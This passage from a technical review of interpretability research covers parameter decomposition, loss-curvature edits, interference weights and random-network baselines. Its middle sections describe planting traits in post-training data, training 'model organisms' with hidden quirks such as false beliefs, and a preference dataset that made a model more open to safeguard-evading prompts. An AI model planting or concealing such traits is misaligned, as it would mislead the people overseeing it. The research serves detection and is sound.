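*Patterning* notes that its reasoning assumes gradient descent finds the solutions a Bayesian learner would favour. Actual training starts from one set of random weights, uses the data in one order and stops at a chosen time. Leaving out an example can also send training to a different region of weight space early on, which samples around the finished network would not show.

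The samples may not represent the finished network. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that standard sampling in a Pythia model with a billion weights moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull towards θ* was strong enough to prevent this, the samples depended only on the pull, not on the data.

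They therefore restricted the samples to a region where the predictions barely change. In the closest samples, the loss matched a parabola to within 0.04%. The learning coefficient then reduced to a count of directions with enough curvature, which one can compute from second derivatives alone. The curvatures tapered off without a gap, so this count kept rising as τ increased.

Ji and colleagues also compared the estimated learning coefficients with a circuit of 26 heads and other components that they had identified by intervening on the model as it completed nested brackets. Across all 144 components, the rank correlation between the learning coefficient and the effect of deleting the component was 0.64, but it fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. They did not test susceptibilities. The patterns in susceptibilities might be less affected by poor sampling than the learning coefficient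 is, but susceptibilities are usually estimated with the same kind of sampler.

The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts the mathematics of singular learning theory but disputes its relevance to real networks. The theory is exact when the number of examples grows without limit while the number of weights stays fixed, but real networks have enormous numbers of weights. The theory also needs flat directions to be exactly flat. For the loss w⁴ + 0.01w², the theory's coefficient λ is ½, as for any parabola. But while ε is well above 0.0001, the volume of weights with loss below ε shrinks as if λ were ¼. A measurement at realistic precision would usefully describe the shape of the loss, but it would not give the theory's λ.

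The essay cites modular addition, where experiments confirm a mean-field theory's prediction of the result of Bayesian learning. In this case, the leading term of the free energy comes from the distribution of weights over many neurons, not from a region around a singular point. The essay recommends describing such measurements with terms from physics, such as susceptibility, free energy and heat capacity, without assuming the singular limit. This would not affect the experiments of Baker and colleagues, which the essay praises, because the covariance formula for susceptibilities does not depend on singularities.

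### The same behaviour from different training

Changes in the data can also alter a network in ways that its developers did not intend. Post-training turns a language model into an assistant, often by rewarding responses like those that people preferred in a dataset of comparisons. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from the ideal result of this process:

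π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/k)

where π₀ is the original model's probability of response y to prompt x, r is the reward, and k sets how strongly training resists change. If the preferred responses happen to be more cheerful, so that cheerfulness earns an extra reward of 1, then with k = 1 the odds of a cheerful response rise by a factor of about 2.7, whether or not anyone wanted this.

To find such side effects before training, Bhalla and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to identify concepts that are significantly more or less common in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones. They found that training on Dolci, an open preference dataset, made a model more vulnerable to prompts designed to get around its safeguards.

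They also planted traits, including overconfidence and excessive cheerfulness, in 5% of the post-training data of Llama-3.1-8B, and the traits appeared in the trained model. Subtracting a score for the trait from the reward greatly reduced the trait. Adding a prompt that asks for the trait during training also greatly reduced it, because the model can then produce the trait without changing its usual behaviour. Removing the tokens that expressed the trait worked less reliably when the trait was spread over a whole response. The researchers knew which trait to look for in these tests, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

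Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Model Organism Lottery* whether the way a model learns a behaviour affects how easily researchers can find it inside the model. They used "model organisms", which are models trained to have a known quirk for testing interpretability methods. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each quirk, they trained versions of two small language models in seven ways. Some versions learned from example conversations, some from documents that conveyed the quirk indirectly, and some from pairs of better and worse responses. In the most realistic version, they repeated the post-training of OLMo2-1B, whose training data are public, with the quirk built into part of its original dataset.

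The researchers adjusted the training so that the model versions showed each quirk about equally often, usually within 6 percentage points of the most realistic version. They then applied four interpretability methods, mostly to activations from unrelated text. One uses a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, one amplifies the difference between the quirky and original models' activations, and two translate activations into words.

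The results varied widely among models with the same quirk. No way of training consistently made interpretation easiest across quirks, models and methods, but the realistic version was often among those that made it hardest. Interpretation was generally much harder still for models that had learned a quirk by imitating another model's responses.

This experiment does not isolate the effect of the data, because the training objective changed too. The models also matched only in how often they showed the quirk, so they may have differed in other behaviour. Training almost entirely on examples of the quirk may leave a trace of it in activations on unrelated text, while a few altered examples in a large dataset may not. A method that finds quirks after such concentrated training could therefore miss the same behaviour when it comes from ordinary training.

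## Can the weights be divided into parts by what they do on the data?

Szablewski and colleagues looked for quirks mainly in activations, as most interpretability research does. Activations are easier to study because a layer has far fewer of them than weights. But they reflect the data as well as the network, so it can be hard to tell which one a pattern comes from.

### Patterns that the network never uses

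Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and computes x + 2y. In the data, every pair (x, y) lies on one complicated curve. A sparse autoencoder trained on these activations might learn hundreds of features, each for a short stretch of the curve. The curve is a real regularity in the data, but the network doesn't use it to compute the output. The output depends only on how far a point lies along the direction (1, 2), and finding that direction requires looking at the weights applied to x and y.

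Features that are easy to interpret can also differ from the ones the network uses. Suppose later layers read an object's colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder is trained to use as few features at a time as possible, so it would learn "blue square", "red square", "blue circle" and "red circle" rather than separate colour and shape features, because each object then needs only one feature instead of two.

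### Weights that depend on context

Weights alone are ambiguous too. If y always equals x in the data, the weights (1, 2) and (3, 0) on x and y give the same output for every input that occurs, and you can't tell this from the weights.

A single weight can also serve two computations. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes a network that must double two features but has only one number to store them in. It can store one feature as positive values and the other as negative values, so that a single weight of 2 doubles either one, depending on the input.

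Other weights have no function. Networks often represent more features than a layer has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a network must compress three features into two dimensions and then recover them. It can place the features 120° apart. Multiplying the matrix that compresses the features by the one that recovers them then gives a weight of 1 from each feature to itself and −0.5 to each of the others. If only the first feature is active, the totals are (1, −0.5, −0.5), and ReLU turns them into (1, 0, 0), which is correct. If the first two are active, the network outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). The −0.5 weights are a side effect of having too few dimensions, and the error they cause depends on how often two features are active at once in the data.

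Olah and colleagues call these interference weights. They trained two small networks from different random seeds to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights were unrelated between the two. In a harder task, the useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size threshold could separate them. Olah and colleagues describe these results as very preliminary.

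### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves, using the data to decide where to divide them. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of outer products:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Part c reads the input along v_c and writes to the output along u_c. The singular value decomposition has the same form, but it depends only on the matrix, not on the data. For example, the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the data contain only those two inputs, each input uses one singular part. If the data contain only (1, 0) and (0, 1), each input uses both singular parts. Dividing W into its two columns is then better because each input needs only one part. One part turns (1, 0) into (2, 1), and the other turns (0, 1) into (1, 2).

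In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) set four requirements for the parts. The parts must add up to the original weights. Each input should need as few parts as possible. Removing any combination of the parts that an input does not need, wholly or partly, must leave the output almost unchanged. Each part should be simple.

The words "in any combination" exclude decompositions that merely memorise the network's answers. Without them, one could invent a separate part for every training example, choose it to give the right output on that example, and call the other parts unnecessary there. This would reproduce every output but reveal nothing about the network. Such a decomposition fails when some of the supposedly unnecessary parts are switched back on, because they change the output.

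The method has gone through three versions since early 2025. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the first version selected the most important parts for each input, ran the network again with only those parts, and trained them to reproduce the original output. Each part was as large as the whole network, which took too much memory for large models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* introduced the second version, which builds parts from outer products and trains a separate network to predict how necessary each part is. It tests the predictions by removing parts at random.

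The third version, called VPD, also searches for the most damaging removals. For each part and each position in the text, the prediction network gives an importance g_c between 0 and 1. VPD then multiplies the part by a number m_c that can lie anywhere between g_c and 1, so it can remove an unimportant part completely but must keep an essential one. Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

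1. the change in the output for the most damaging choice of m_c, which the program finds by gradient ascent
2. the change in the output for random choices of m_c
3. the sum of g_cᵖ over all parts and positions, where p is a positive constant
4. the sum of g_cᵖ log₂(1 + n_c), where n_c is the total of g_cᵖ for part c over the batch
5. the size of any remainder Δ that the parts leave out of W.

The fourth term separates unrelated computations that fit into one outer product. A part with importance 1 at eight positions contributes 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25.4, to this term. Two parts that each have importance 1 at four of those positions contribute about 18.6 together, although the third term is the same in both cases.

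### From toy models to language models

Parameter decomposition can recover the mechanisms of toy models when researchers know those mechanisms in advance, even if they are spread over several neurons or layers or are in superposition. Other researchers have used the second version of the method to find induction heads in a small transformer trained on an artificial task.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They divided its 24 main matrices, leaving out the embedding and unembedding, into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, the model needed 205 of them at each position in the text. The table shows the model's loss with the remainder Δ left out, and how much of the original training computation would reach the same loss.

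| Parts in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The short description of about 205 parts per position therefore performs like a model with much less training. It is also vulnerable to a deliberate search for the most damaging removals. After 20 steps of this search, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40. Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater robustness is possible, but they don't think complete robustness is desirable, because a search can exploit tiny effects that would almost never matter in practice.

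The number of parts in use seems to depend on the network, not on how many the researchers allow. When they varied the number available eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For comparison, they trained transcoders, which replace a layer's up- and down-projections with a large set of features, few of them active at once. The number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

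VPD can also divide computations that several attention heads share. One query part and one key part together make the model attend to recent tokens. Both have substantial weights in several heads, and removing their joint contribution to the attention scores destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had it.

Tracing a single prediction was harder. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Fourteen parts were enough to predict the bracket correctly with all the others switched off, but the prediction failed completely when the researchers set the other parts to their most damaging strengths. For a similar prediction, a version trained to withstand such settings needed 162 parts. A short explanation of an output may therefore work only because the test removes everything else at once.

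Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They chose a part that is active at the start of emoticons and changed the direction in which it writes, so that the model predicted "o", as in the surprised face ":o". Training a small correction to the same matrix on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. With ten examples, the trained correction changed the model's predictions on unrelated text more than the manual edit did. The example shows that such edits are possible, but it may not be typical, because the researchers chose it knowing that the model had parts devoted to emoticons.

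Larger models have so far required looser conditions. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) use a method called ASPD, which trains the parts together with a set of activation features that each switch one part on or off. ASPD trains the parts of a matrix to reproduce that matrix's own output, whereas VPD judges them by the output of the whole model. They applied ASPD to all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, and to one matrix each from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B.

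To test whether the parts were interpretable, they showed a language model four texts in which a part was active and one in which a different part was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20. For comparison, they treated a transcoder as another way of dividing the weights.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
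| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

In Qwen, removing the ASPD parts most closely tied to a chosen activation feature affected that feature 6.7 times as selectively as removing random parts. For VPD, the ratio was 0.9, no better than chance. Cao and colleagues attribute VPD's weakness to the many layers between the matrix and the final output. That can only be part of the reason, because also training VPD on the matrix's own output raised its score only to 0.25 in Gemma and 0.24 in Qwen.

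ASPD achieves these scores partly because Cao and colleagues dropped two requirements, that the parts add up to W and that the unneeded ones can be removed in any combination. They had found that these requirements had mixed or negative effects on the scores. An ASPD part can therefore usefully describe what a matrix does on typical data without being a piece of the matrix in VPD's sense. By late 2026, nobody in this line of work had divided all the weights of a model with billions of them.

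### Dividing weights by the curvature of the loss

A cheaper method needs no learned parts. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, use K-FAC, the curvature approximation common in influence functions, which combines a matrix A for a layer's input activations with a matrix S for its backward signals. If v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, and u is an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ, the loss has curvature λμ in the weight direction uvᵀ. The curvature is high if the activations are large along v on average and the loss is sensitive to the layer's output along u. Every weight matrix is a sum of such directions:

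W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The data and gradients determine the directions, and W determines only how much of each it contains. In the two-pixel example, A has eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1. If S has eigenvalues 1 and 0.2, the four curvatures are 1.9, 0.38, 0.1 and 0.02. The first is 79% of their sum.

Earlier research found that the loss curves sharply around individual memorised examples. Merullo and colleagues argue that this pattern reverses when the curvature is averaged over many examples. If each of 1,000 memorised examples creates a curvature of 100 in its own direction, the average curvature in each of those directions is only 0.1. A direction that every example uses, with a curvature of 1 each time, has an average curvature of 1. Low-curvature directions should therefore contain most of what the network memorised.

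To test this, they used about 20 million tokens to collect A and S for OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They then edited the up- and gate-projections in three late layers, keeping only the highest-curvature directions that together made up 60% of the total curvature. The edit needs no labels, because K-FAC uses answers sampled from the model's own predictions. The table shows how often the model still completed memorised passages and quotations word for word. The BalancedSubnet method trains a model to forget a given list of passages.

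| Edit | Training passages | Historical quotations | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Low curvature removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Small singular values removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

The curvature edit generalised much better than BalancedSubnet to quotations that neither method had used. But removing small singular values, which requires only the weights, worked about as well as the curvature edit. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the singular vectors may happen to line up with the main activation directions, which would fit the overlaps Staats and colleagues measured. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in the one-billion-weight version of the model, where 27.7% of the quotations survived it, compared with 39.6% after removing small singular values. Choosing which layers to edit still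 required memorised examples.

They also tested the curvature edit in a more controlled case, a vision transformer that they trained on ImageNet with 10% of the labels replaced by random ones. The edit reduced the share of relabelled pictures that received their memorised wrong label from 81.6% to 3.5%. Two-thirds of the relabelled pictures received their correct label, which the network had never seen for them, and accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Removing small singular values suppressed the wrong labels equally well but raised accuracy on new pictures only to 67.8%.

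The edit affected the language model's other abilities unevenly. The model kept 95–106% of its original scores on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions whose answers were in a supplied text, but only 74–86% on questions about facts from memory and 66–74% on mathematics. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, barely fell, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

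The method separates widely shared computation from rarely used computation, and which computation counts as rarely used depends on the text used to compute A and S. These results do not show that the model had memorised its arithmetic, because a precise calculation that few texts require would also have low average curvature, as Merullo and colleagues acknowledge. They also expect that memorised passages could return after further training.

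### Interference weights in a language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer at Anthropic. The model has 2.9 million weights and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its up- and down-projections with a transcoder and multiplied out the remaining matrices to get a direct weight for each pair of tokens, positions or features. This produced about 331 million "virtual weights", more than 100 times the number of weights in the original model.

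The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" goes to the output token "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make the predictions worse. The researchers found it while studying how the model completes ACETYLCHOLINE, where "E" should follow "IN".

They measured two properties of each weight. Its helpfulness is the rise in the average loss when one removes it, which is negative for a harmful weight. This is the more direct measure, but it is expensive to compute. Its effectiveness estimates how much it changes the predictions, whether for better or worse:

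effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a is the vector of amounts the weight adds to the tokens' logits, the variance uses the model's own probabilities p, and E is the average over the data. Suppose a weight adds 0.1 to the logit of one of two tokens that each have probability ½. Its effectiveness in that context is 0.00125. A weight that adds 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of only 0.00005. Like Xu's experiments on small singular values, this measure mainly reflects differences between plausible tokens.

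Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and put "E" in second place. Across the whole model, removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the same number of weights chosen by size raised the loss far more.

Effectiveness only partly separated helpful weights from harmful ones. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range. In a larger sample, about 48% of all virtual weights had positive helpfulness. Even counting only the statistically clear cases, there are tens of millions of helpful virtual weights, more than the total number of weights in the original model. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the virtual weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but the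 estimate ignores the effects of removing many weights together.

Individual weights can also be misleading because other paths can cancel their effects. One feature responds to line breaks in computer code, but the line-break token has only a small positive weight, and the feature's largest positive input weights come from positions in the text. A second path through attention supplies position information that almost exactly cancels this positional input, leaving little more than a constant.

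The researchers suspect that a better set of features, rather than a better score, would make the model simple to read. Their effectiveness measure also relies on a second-order approximation, which can miss the flat directions that singular learning theory describes.

### Random networks as a test

An untrained network can be a null model for an interpretability method, just as the Marchenko–Pastur law is for a weight spectrum. If the method explains random weights as convincingly as trained ones, its explanations are not evidence of learning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists several kinds of interpretability method that produce false findings on random networks. The title refers to a similar false finding from 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain areas that seemed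 to respond to the emotions shown.

Their remedy is to apply the same method to B randomised copies of the network and compare the scores:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a result passes the usual 5% threshold only if it beats every copy. This test was applied to probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a layer's activations. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but they didn't do significantly better than probes on random copies of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers.

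The test matters for the weight decompositions because some of the evidence for them is similar. The odd-one-out test measures whether a part is active on similar texts, and Heap and colleagues found that a related score often did not distinguish trained from random transformers. They recommend routine random baselines and measures of how abstract the features are. Cao and colleagues compared their results with removing random parts, which is a different control because those parts come from the same trained matrix. Turner and colleagues' helpfulness score should be harder to reproduce on random weights, because there is no reason to expect an untrained network's most effective weights to lower the loss.

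The result also depends on how the network is randomised. In a test with Pythia, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers, because the embeddings contain some information about where places are. If they had randomised the embeddings too, they would have attributed that information to the later layers.

A random network still computes a function, so it should have a correct decomposition. In Staats and colleagues' partly frozen image classifier, a good decomposition would have to include the random layers, since the network fails without them. Comparing trained and random networks can therefore show whether a method detects the effects of training, but not whether its explanation of a trained network is correct. Méloux and colleagues warn that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network. Choosing between them requires further interventions,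 such as the removals that VPD searches for, on inputs not used to find the explanations.
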